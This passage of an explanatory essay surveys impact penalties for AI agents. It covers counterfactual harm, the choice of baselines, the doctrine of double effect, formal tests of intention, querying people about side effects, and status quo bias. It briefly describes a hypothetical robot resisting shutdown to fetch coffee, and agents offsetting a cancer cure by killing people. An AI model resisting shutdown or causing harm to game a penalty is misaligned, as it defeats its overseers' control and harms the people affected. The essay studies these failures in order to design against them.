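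Beckers turns this into a number by adding the increase in the chance of the harm to $\alpha$ times the increase in the chance of causing it. If a robot at the wall could only carry on or stop, carrying on would score $0.05 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty would be 0.55$D$ instead of 0.05$D$ and would no longer fall to zero if the takeover were certain.

### Harm compared with a default action

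Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off an action makes a person than a default action would have done. Let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ the default action, $x$ the circumstances and $y$ the actual outcome. $U$ is the value of the result to the person. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}.$$

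The formula averages the losses over the outcomes $y^*$ that the default might have led to on this occasion. An agent subtracts $\lambda h$ from its usual objective, where $\lambda$ sets its aversion to causing harm. This is close to an impact penalty with an inaction baseline and a decrease-only measure, except that somebody has to supply the person's values.

A medical example shows why the comparison has to concern the particular occasion. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected harm of the first treatment is 0 because it kills nobody.

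In the standard problem of omission, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default, so Alice does no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

Richens and colleagues illustrate pre-emption with a case in which Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the total harm of Alice's theft is zero. They therefore also define a path-specific harm, which leaves out chosen routes by which an action has its effects. If we leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, Eve still steals nothing in the comparison where Alice doesn't steal, and Bob keeps his clubs. The direct harm of Alice's theft is then the full value of the clubs. Similarly, if we leave out each robot's effect on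 its partner, each robot at the wall does a direct harm of $D$.

The designer has to choose between total and direct harm. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, she shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. They count the theft as harmful and the shooting as not harmful overall, using direct harm for the first and total harm for the second. Alice's reason for acting explains the difference, but the formula doesn't include it.

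### The dispute over defaults

Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have caused a better one. They judge causation by the Halpern-Pearl test. They call the harm strict only if switching to the alternative, without holding other facts fixed, would not have left the person worse off.

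Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The crash injures its passenger, Bob, but hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. The harm isn't strict if the car's only alternative was to keep going. But if, as Bob argues, the car could have alerted him and he would then have avoided both obstacles, the harm is strict.

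Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful under the rival definition, since it is no worse than itself. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient even though following them was the default. Richens and colleagues reply that we can compare the treatment with no treatment instead. That answers the example, but it makes the result depend even more on who chooses the comparison. Beckers and colleagues likewise object to path-specific harm because they see no principled way to choose the paths.

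In return, Richens and colleagues argue that the Halpern-Pearl test finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and an officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The test lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the test counts the officer's decision to stay on the bank as a cause of the death, even though the soldier would have died either way.

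This has much the same form as Alice's theft. In both cases we hold fixed that somebody did nothing, although they would have acted if the agent had behaved differently. The method seems right for Alice and wrong for the officer, probably because Alice took the clubs herself while the officer only failed to help. Foot's account separates the two, since Alice started the sequence that ended in Bob's loss. The formal test allows omissions to be causes and treats them like actions.

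Richens and colleagues also object to measuring harm against a default level of well-being because the method fails when one person repairs the harm another has done. If Alice steals Bob's money and Eve replaces it, Bob ends up at his default level, so the theft no longer counts as harm. Similarly, a robot could escape a penalty for breaking a vase if somebody else bought a new one.

### A vase that is already falling

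Now suppose a draught tips a vase off a shelf, and a lone agent smashes it a moment before it would have hit the floor.

| Method | Penalty for smashing the vase | What the agent needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 0 | A prediction of what happens if it does nothing |
| Shapley value, absent agents do nothing | 0 | A prediction for every group of agents, or for a sample |
| Shapley value as Mu and Najib use it | $D$ if it could have caught the vase, otherwise 0 | The best action of each absent agent as well |
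| Halpern-Pearl test | $D$ | A causal model that separates the blow from the fall |
| Counterfactual harm, total | 0 | A causal model and the owner's values |
| Counterfactual harm, direct | $D$ | The same, and a choice of paths |
| Harm as Beckers and colleagues define it | $D$ if the default is a whole vase | A causal model, the owner's values and a default level |

(The table charges $D$ for any breakage that a method attributes to the agent, and assumes that doing nothing is the default action.)

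The inaction baseline is the easiest of these to compute. The Halpern-Pearl test may require searching every combination of facts that could be held fixed, which quickly becomes impractical as the causal model grows. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases of harm to need only small models. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. Other tools assign responsibility after the event, when there is more time. *AUDITA* (2026), for example, combines a record of what autonomous agents did with a program that attributes bad outcomes to them.

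A penalty of zero matters little when the other source of harm is a draught, because the owner loses the vase either way and no penalty can influence the wind. It matters a great deal at the wall, where the other source is a robot that also responds to penalties. A designer can distinguish these cases with a baseline in which all of their agents do nothing at once. Smashing the falling vase still adds nothing to the penalty, but both robots at the wall face the full 100 points, whether the job needs one of them or two. Building a backup doesn't reduce the agent's penalty either, because the backup also does nothing in the baseline.

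On its own, this baseline would also penalize a robot in another room for what other robots break, which gives that robot a reason to police them. The designer could limit the penalty to robots that pass a causal test, but would then have to build the causal model. If the second robot at the wall belongs to another company, the designer can't assume that it will respond to the same penalty, so "if I don't, someone else will" may be an accurate prediction.

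## Curing cancer: intended results and foreseen side effects

Even when a designer knows which agent caused a change, they still have to decide whether the change was wanted. Arbital describes an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It finds a cure and then takes steps to keep the world's annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

Suppose 100 people die on an island each year, 20 of them from cancer. The agent earns 50 points for a cure and loses 1 point for each death more or fewer that year than in the initial inaction baseline.

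| What the agent does | Deaths that year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Cures cancer | 80 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Cures cancer and kills 20 other people | 100 | 50 |

This is offsetting, as when the agent put the vase back on the conveyor belt. A decrease-only measure would ignore the 20 survivors, so the agent would gain nothing by killing anyone. But it would not be penalized for the killings either, because total deaths would not rise above the baseline. A measure that recorded each person's fate separately would penalize them. A cure also reduces hospitals' incomes. If a decrease-only measure counted that as a loss, the agent could lower its penalty by making people ill with something else.

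The stepwise baseline penalizes the cure and the killings separately, at 20 points each, so the agent stops after the cure. But it can fail to penalize a single act that does both. On his site TurnTrout, Alexander Turner mentions a drug that cures patients of cancer and also kills them at the time they would have died anyway. The drug avoids the penalty because it doesn't change when anyone dies, so it scores 50, while a real cure scores 30. Some people had suggested calling this ex ante offsetting, but Turner was unsure because he doubted that an action's later effects can be cleanly separated.

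Fewer deaths are a task effect, meaning a change the task is meant to produce. Lower hospital incomes are a by-product that most people would accept, and nobody wants the killings. The deviation measure cannot distinguish these effects because it records only how far each one departs from the baseline.

### Exempting whatever follows from success

Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would exempt too much. In an example from Arbital, an AI has to paint all cars pink. The exemption rightly covers people noticing that their cars are pink. But if the AI uses paint made of tiny self-copying machines that keep copying themselves and eat some bystanders, the exemption covers that harm too, because it also follows from painting the cars.

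The designer could exempt only the consequences people are happy with, but would then have to specify which those are, and impact penalties were supposed to be simpler than that. Arbital also discusses exempting the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. Most ways of painting a car pink let people see that it is pink, and few involve self-copying machines. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it could go wrong. If most ways of shutting down a nuclear power plant released some radioactivity, the release would be exempt, even though people would want the agent to look for a way that released none.

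Krakovna and her co-authors proposed penalizing only effects that are unnecessary for the objective. Turner objected that this leaves much of the difficulty in defining "necessary". Breaking eggs is necessary for making an omelette, but reducing deaths is not necessary for producing a cancer cure, because an agent could produce one that nobody ever takes. Yet fewer deaths are the reason for wanting a cure.

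### A test of proportion

The simplest penalty separates task effects from side effects by their price. As Krakovna and colleagues put it, the designer distinguishes intended from unintended effects by balancing the task reward against the penalty. The agent causes an effect of size $d$ whenever avoiding it would lose more reward than the penalty takes:

$$\text{reward lost by avoiding the effect} > \beta d.$$

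In the earlier example of the vase and the omelette, with $\beta = 50$, the agent loses 25 points for breaking either the vase or the eggs, so it spares the vase and breaks the eggs.

These results depend on the size of the rewards. If the way around the vase took 30 extra moves, the agent would break the vase, even though nobody would want it broken any more than before. Making an omelette would still require breaking eggs if it earned only 20 points, but the agent would leave them whole. The inequality tests whether the damage is proportionate to the agent's gain, and the result would be the same whatever the agent's purpose.

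An effect that passes this test is still penalized. The agent on the island cures cancer because the reward of 50 exceeds the penalty of 20, but it can still gain 20 points by undoing the result. The designer could remove this incentive by rewarding the agent for every year in which fewer people die, as with the vase that stays off the belt. The designer would then have to specify fewer deaths as the intended result.

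### The doctrine of double effect

Moral philosophers have an older test that does take purpose into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 statement, someone may do something with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

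1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough.

The doctrine of double effect is usually illustrated with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The other bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Both pilots do harm, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't separate them. The doctrine forbids the first raid because the deaths are a means to the pilot's end, but it can permit the second because they are a side effect. Plausible versions also require people to keep the harm as small as they can, and Michael Walzer has argued that this includes accepting some extra risk themselves.

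An impact penalty roughly covers the fourth condition and the requirement to keep harm small. The agent causes damage only when enough reward depends on it, and it switches to a less harmful plan when doing so loses little reward. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the second and third conditions.

Two museum robots each earn 50 points for carrying a parcel to the next room. A broken glass case adds 0.5 to the deviation and $\beta$ is 20, so breaking one loses 10 points. A longer route that avoids the case loses 15. The first robot finds the connecting door locked and smashes the case to set off the alarm, which will open the door. The second robot finds the door open and knocks the case over as it squeezes past. Each scores 40, compared with 35 for the long route, so both robots break a case.

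Both robots receive the same penalty, but the doctrine treats them differently. The first robot uses the breakage as a means, which the third condition rules out. The second may go ahead if delivering the parcel is worth breaking a glass case. Few people would care much about this difference when only glass breaks, and the doctrine is mainly about grave harms. The difference matters more if a guard stands in place of the case, and one robot knocks him down to set off the alarm while the other knocks him down because it is hurrying.

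The difference also matters in practice, because an agent that uses damage as a means will work to make sure the damage happens. If the museum fits tougher glass, the first robot has a reason to hit harder, while the second can bump into the case and carry on.

The traditional Catholic version of the third condition never allows harm as a means. Other versions require a stronger justification for harm as a means than for harm as a by-product. A designer could imitate these versions by tripling the penalty for damage that serves as a means. Smashing the case would then score 20, so the first robot would take the long route, which scores 35. The second robot would still squeeze past, which scores 40.

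### How close the harm is to the plan

Applying the third condition requires an exact description of the means. The first robot needs the alarm to register a break, but its plan would work just as well if the glass mended itself a second later. If the means is described as the alarm registering a break, the museum's loss of the case is only a by-product of the first robot's plan too.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two operations that save a pregnant woman's life. Defenders of the doctrine traditionally say that a doctor who performs an abortion intends the death of the fetus, while a doctor who removes a cancerous uterus only foresees it. It is hard to see why the death is a means in the first operation but a by-product in the second, and no solution is generally accepted.

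Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by looking at how the agent uses the victim. In what he called direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and they are harmed partly as a result. The harm itself doesn't have to be useful. The robot that knocks the guard down to set off the alarm uses his fall, so this is direct agency even though his injury does nothing for the robot. Quinn thought direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does.

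This version covers some acts that defenders of the doctrine wanted to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to shield others. Defenders usually say that he only foresees his death, but his act is direct agency by Quinn's definition, so something else has to explain why he may do it. His consent probably matters, but the doctrine doesn't mention it.

Another objection, which the encyclopedia associates with T. M. Scanlon, is that intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible. On this view, a bad intention reveals a fault in how someone deliberated, but it can't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. A defender can reply that the doctrine is meant to guide people who are still deciding what to do, by ruling out plans that depend on harming someone. This reply is especially strong for machines, because a designer chooses how an agent will deliberate in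 many future cases. Even if Scanlon is right, a designer has good reason not to build in the fault that makes a robot hit tougher glass harder.

Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people may also call a harm intended because they already disapprove of the act. Suppose someone steers a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a man. We may be more willing to say that they intended his death if they were trying to spare a rare wildflower than if they were trying to save five people, though his death helps achieve neither aim. A formal definition of intention would at least treat the two cases alike.

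### Definitions that a program can apply

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote most of the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic so that a theorem prover can check them. Their program can help build a new agent or check the plans of an existing one. To test whether a bad effect is a means, it removes every statement about the things involved in that effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the glass case, the first robot can't set off the alarm and the door stays shut, so breaking the case was a means. The second robot still gets through without the case, so breaking it was a by-product.

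Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this test is far from perfect. It works poorly when the two effects involve the same object. If a robot scratches a vase while delivering it, removing the vase also removes the delivery, so the test wrongly counts the scratch as a means to the delivery. They also left out a condition that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, because checking it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives.

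A different approach asks whether the agent would still have a reason to choose its plan if the outcome were certain anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, developed one version, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined it. In simplified form, an agent that follows plan $\pi$ intends the outcome $Y = y$ if there is an alternative plan $\hat\pi$ such that

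$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y=y}].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the agent's expected total reward, and the subscript means that $Y$ takes the value $y$ whatever the agent does. The full definition also excludes any outcome that is unnecessary for the comparison, so that a by-product isn't counted along with a real aim.

| | Smashes the case for the alarm | Breaks it while squeezing past |
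|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen plan | 40 | 40 |
| Best alternative if the case breaks anyway | Waits for the door to open: 50 − 10 = 40 | Takes the long route: 35 − 10 = 25 |
| Does the robot intend the breakage? | Yes | No |

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Their definition also counts necessary steps as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

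The problem of closeness comes back in the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a trolley heading for five people. Someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted it intended it to hit him but didn't intend his death. If one variable covers both, that person intended his death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using the single variable for someone who can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

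Their definition also requires comparing the chosen act with a set of alternatives, which works much like a baseline. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents.

The formula's test works well for part of the cancer case. If 20 other people on the island were going to die anyway, the agent could score 50 with the cure alone, so it intends the deaths of the people it kills. By the same reasoning, it intends the deaths from the drug that kills patients on schedule, which the stepwise baseline misses.

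But the test doesn't identify the point of the task. The agent earns its 50 points for a cure, so it would still work on one if deaths were certain to fall to 80 without it. Fewer deaths are therefore a side effect for the agent, although they are what its designers want. If a designer exempted whatever the agent intends, the exemption would cover the killings but not the lives saved. To forbid the killings using the doctrine, a designer would first have to label them as bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program likewise needs a value for each effect in advance.

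### Testing real systems for intention

A designer often can't inspect what an agent believes or wants, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. If the agent changes its plan when someone guarantees an outcome, that is evidence that the agent intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its plan only to do better.

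They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so the coin wasn't its reason for running there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it had intended to get the coin.

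Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints when the question already mentioned a banana, but it still hinted at a banana when the question mentioned an apple instead.

Another test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result means GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. With a language model, a tester can guarantee an outcome only by changing the prompt, and that change may affect the answer in other ways.

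The agents in the conveyor belt experiments raise a different difficulty, because they learned a table of values for their actions and had no model of what would happen next. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents may still have intentions, but concedes that it seems contradictory for an agent to intend a result when it has no idea what its actions will lead to. Researchers also have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) repeats a remark from a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown that calls the attempt to write one "the road to hell".

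A designer can also leave intention out of the definition of responsibility. Beckers bases responsibility on what an agent causes and what it believes it could have avoided, partly so that the definition suits systems with only minimal agency. Under this definition, both museum robots would be responsible for the broken glass if they foresaw it, since each could have taken the long route. The law is also often strict about foreseen by-products. Ward and colleagues cite Hal Ashton's example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths don't help the bomber, but the law treats them as indirectly intended and the bomber as a murderer.

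### Asking a person what may change

The point of a task depends on what people want, so an agent could ask them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into free features, which the agent may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until a person tells it otherwise.

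In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Three others go through a closed door, and two of these also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. Before asking anything, the robot works out which answers could affect its plan. It doesn't ask about a third box or an outer door, because neither is on a route it would choose.

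The robot then chooses its question by minimax regret, which means making the worst possible missed opportunity as small as it can. Suppose the user has allowed the door and forbidden the carpet. The route through the door alone scores 5, moving the first box would raise this to 8, and moving the second would raise it to 7. The robot may ask about only one box. It asks about the first, because if the answer is no, the best route it could have missed is worth 7, a regret of 2. If it asked about the second and the answer was no, it could have missed a route worth 8, a regret of 3.

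Sometimes every useful plan changes something the agent isn't sure it may change. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues look for the fewest questions an agent can ask to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) has agents learn from users' feedback about side effects instead.

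On the island, a person could mark deaths from cancer as free and deaths from other causes as locked. The agent could then cure cancer but couldn't kill anyone to offset the drop in deaths. Neither the penalty nor the definitions of intention could make this distinction without information about what people value.

However, the rule forbids any plan that leads to a state where a locked feature differs from its starting value, even if someone else makes the change. If a resident were about to walk across the carpet in muddy boots, the robot would have a reason to stop them. The starting-state baseline produces this same interference. A designer could avoid it by comparing locked features with an inaction baseline instead.

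A cancer cure would also change far more features than anyone could list. Arbital suggests using an impact measure to decide what to ask about. The agent would report the largest expected effects of its plan, and its operators would approve the ones they want, such as longer lives and a growing population. The measure would then have to identify every large effect, but it wouldn't have to distinguish intended effects from side effects. But approval removes the penalty for an effect, so the agent gains whenever its operators approve something, even by mistake. Arbital warns that the designer would have to keep the agent from seeking out effects that its operators are likely to approve wrongly.

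## An asteroid on course for Earth: should the default be the standard?

An agent that cures cancer departs from the default because its task requires it to. In 2018, during an online debate over Alexander Turner's proposal to penalize changes in attainable utility, a critic objected that the agent could not stop an asteroid from wiping people out if nobody had assigned it that task, even if it knew that people wanted it to. The critic suspected that no impact measure could be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent useful. Turner replied that his method partly responded to people's wishes, because people can switch off an agent they disapprove of, which the penalty takes into account. He also warned against treating a problem as impossible just because nobody yet sees how to solve it.

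Suppose an agent earns 10 points for repairing satellites. It notices an asteroid that will destroy a city, and it could push the asteroid aside using fuel worth 1 point. The loss of the city adds 1 to the deviation, and $\beta$ is 100. For comparison, suppose a different asteroid will miss the Earth, but the agent could use the same amount of fuel to push it into the city.

| Penalty | Ignores the asteroid that will hit | Deflects it | Pushes the harmless one into the city |
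|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 − 100 = −90 | 9 | 9 − 100 = −91 |
| Inaction, decrease-only | 10 | 9 | 9 − 100 = −91 |
| Inaction, absolute | 10 | 9 − 100 = −91 | 9 − 100 = −91 |

With an inaction baseline and an absolute measure, the agent is penalized as much for saving the city as for destroying it. A decrease-only measure removes the penalty for the rescue, but the agent still lets the asteroid hit to save 1 point of fuel. Neither measure penalizes the agent for doing nothing. If the designer made deflection part of the task, the reward for it would have to exceed 1 point with the decrease-only measure and 101 points with the absolute one.

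A decrease-only measure also has to count the right things as losses. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases five tonnes of poison, and each earns 50 points. With a penalty of 1 point per tonne, the poisonous reaction scores 45 and the harmless one 40. Raising the penalty widens the gap, and a high enough penalty shuts the plant down. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide should use it, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

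Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that none of the leading methods can tell good large effects from bad ones. They also describe what happens when the default itself contains a catastrophe. In their example, a second AI will destroy the Earth unless the first one stops it. The bonus for future tasks depends on what the agent could still have achieved after doing nothing, which in this case is nothing at all. The bonus therefore falls to zero even if the first AI prevents the disaster, and from then on only the task reward guides it. An asteroid would have the same effect. An agent that had deflected it could go on to wreck the city without losing any bonus. (Schimpf and Fluri offer this as a hypothesis and did not run experiments.)

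### Why people may favour the default

People also tend to favour whatever they have or whatever will happen anyway. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias when it is a mistake, meaning that someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it preserves the status quo. They describe several experiments:

- Experimenters gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group large chocolate bars, then let everyone swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, although chance had decided who got which.
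- William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance. An option became much more popular when the story said that much of the money was already invested that way.
- Raymond Hartman and colleagues offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

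The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be a mistake. The electricity customers' choices are harder to justify, though those with a reliable supply may have bought equipment that depended on it. Bostrom and Ord accept that each result has other possible explanations, but say further experiments have ruled out many of these, including the trouble of switching.

Another experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, closely resembles choosing a baseline. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. The other group chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance of no deaths, and only 22 percent took the certain option. Both groups had the same choice, but the first description starts from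 a world where everybody dies and the second from one where nobody does. Bostrom and Ord cite a 2001 review for later confirmations of this effect.

An inaction baseline corresponds to the first description and a starting-state baseline to the second. If the penalty is 1 point per death and the agent uses a decrease-only measure, an agent with a starting-state baseline loses 600 points if it does nothing and an expected 400 with either programme, so it has a reason to fight the disease. An agent with an inaction baseline loses nothing in any of these cases.

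Omission bias is a related tendency. Bostrom and Ord, citing Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, describe it as preferring harm from not acting to lesser harm from acting, even when no moral rule forbids the action. They report a suggestion that it explains some results that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. In the asteroid case, keeping the city as it is requires action, so status quo bias would favor deflecting the asteroid and omission bias would favor letting it hit.

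### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in debates about human enhancement. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. Most people would say no. Holding both views implies that the current level of intelligence is better than slightly higher or lower levels. Few points on a long scale are better than the points on both sides of them, so anyone who rejects changes in both directions should explain why the current level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

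We can apply this test to an absolute measure. Suppose 100 people in a region die each year by default, and the agent loses 1 point for each death above or below that number. It loses 10 points whether deaths rise to 110 or fall to 90. Anyone who defends these penalties as judgements about the results must explain why 100 deaths is better than 90. The explanation would also have to change with the default. If 110 people died by default, the agent would lose 10 points for reducing deaths to 100, which incurred no penalty when 100 was the default.

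A decrease-only measure passes the test, because the agent loses no points when deaths fall to 90. But the agent would give up as many as 10 points to stop deaths from rising by ten and none to make them fall by ten. This is an extreme form of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than missed gains.

The test covers only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord leave room for other moral considerations, including the distinction between acting and allowing. That distinction could justify a larger penalty for causing ten deaths than for failing to prevent ten, but not a penalty for preventing them, since nobody who accepts the distinction thinks a rescue is as bad as a killing. So the objection to absolute measures doesn't depend on Rachels's argument that letting someone die is as bad as killing them.

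### The double reversal test

The second test combines two meanings of "status quo", the present level of something and the level it will reach if nobody intervenes. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

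The two meanings match two kinds of baseline. Suppose the average score on an intelligence test is 100, the poison lowers it by 10 and the therapy raises it by 10. An agent with an absolute measure loses 1 point for each point by which the average score differs from its baseline. In the last column, the agent has already given the therapy, perhaps because someone rewarded it for doing so.

| Baseline | When the poison arrives | When the poison is about to disappear |
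|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Gives the therapy | Adds new poison |
| Initial inaction | Withholds the therapy | Adds new poison |
| Stepwise inaction | Withholds the therapy | Lets scores rise |
| Most people's judgement | Give the therapy | Let scores rise |

With a decrease-only measure, no version of the agent has a reason to add poison, and the version that uses the starting state as its baseline still gives the therapy. But that baseline also leads an agent to take a hungry person's sushi off a conveyor belt.

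### Reasons for keeping things as they are

Bostrom and Ord do not claim that every preference for the status quo is a bias. They discuss several ways such a preference can pass the test, and two apply directly to impact penalties.

Change can be disruptive in itself. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people's present heights. But the disruption happens once, while the benefits of a change may last. If a reform saves ten lives a year and the disruption is as bad as 15 deaths, the reform is worthwhile by the end of its second year. The stepwise baseline fits this defence fairly well, because it penalises the agent once. Under initial inaction, the agent would lose points every year, as if the disruption never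 ended.

Risk is the other reason. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, since results may turn out better than expected as well as worse.

Suppose an asteroid will hit with probability $p$, and that deflecting it would then certainly save the city. If it was going to miss, the push sends it into the city with probability $q$. Pushing it lowers the expected damage only if

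$$p > (1-p)\,q.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.05$, the agent should leave the asteroid alone, because 0.02 is less than 0.049. With $p = 0.9$, it should clearly act. Deliberate misuse adds to the risk. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* quotes Toby Ord's warning that methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The risk defence can justify strong reluctance to act when the agent is unsure, but not a penalty that stays the same however sure the agent becomes.

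People's settled expectations provide a further defence. A robot that rearranges a library may improve the order of the books and still leave regular readers unable to find them. People who have planned around one arrangement lose something when it changes, even if they would have been equally happy with the new one from the start. This could justify penalties for changes in both directions. But people plan around what they expect, which may differ from what will happen by default. The city's residents have made plans for next year that assume the city will still be there. The agent would upset those expectations far more by letting the asteroid hit than by deflecting it.

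### A world that people have already arranged

The defence most closely connected to impact penalties comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. When a robot enters a house, people have usually lived there for some time and arranged things to suit themselves. An action chosen without knowing their wishes is more likely to spoil this arrangement than to improve it. Shah and colleagues think this is why inaction baselines are appealing. The argument also answers the reversal test, because it gives a reason why the present level of something may be better than slightly higher or lower levels.

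They went further and used the arrangement as evidence of what people want. Suppose Alice has crossed a room ten times and a vase in her path is still unbroken. If she didn't care about the vase and had an even chance of knocking it over each time, it would have survived with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If she cared and avoided it 99 percent of the time, that probability would be about 0.90. An unbroken vase is therefore about 900 times more likely if she cared.

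Their algorithm makes this kind of comparison for many possible sets of preferences. For each set $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state $s_0$, and it chooses the set that makes this state most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta).$$

It assumes that Alice usually chooses the better action when it is much better than the alternatives, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot then combines the preferences it infers with its task reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an unworn carpet on a possible route. People must have chosen to walk around it, so the robot should too.

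Shah and colleagues compared four agents in small gridworlds. The first had only the task reward. The second also had a penalty for departing from the starting state, the third had relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline, and the fourth used the inferred preferences.

| World | Task reward only | Starting state | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
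| Vase on the shortest route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks it | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Train that needs a new battery | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

(In the third world, the task reward did not mention the train.)

The agent with the starting-state penalty immediately broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. The battery world is a small version of the asteroid case, because something people value will be lost by default. Both penalties counted using a battery as a side effect. The fourth agent saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that Alice wanted it to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because it couldn't tell the two preferences apart from the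 evidence.

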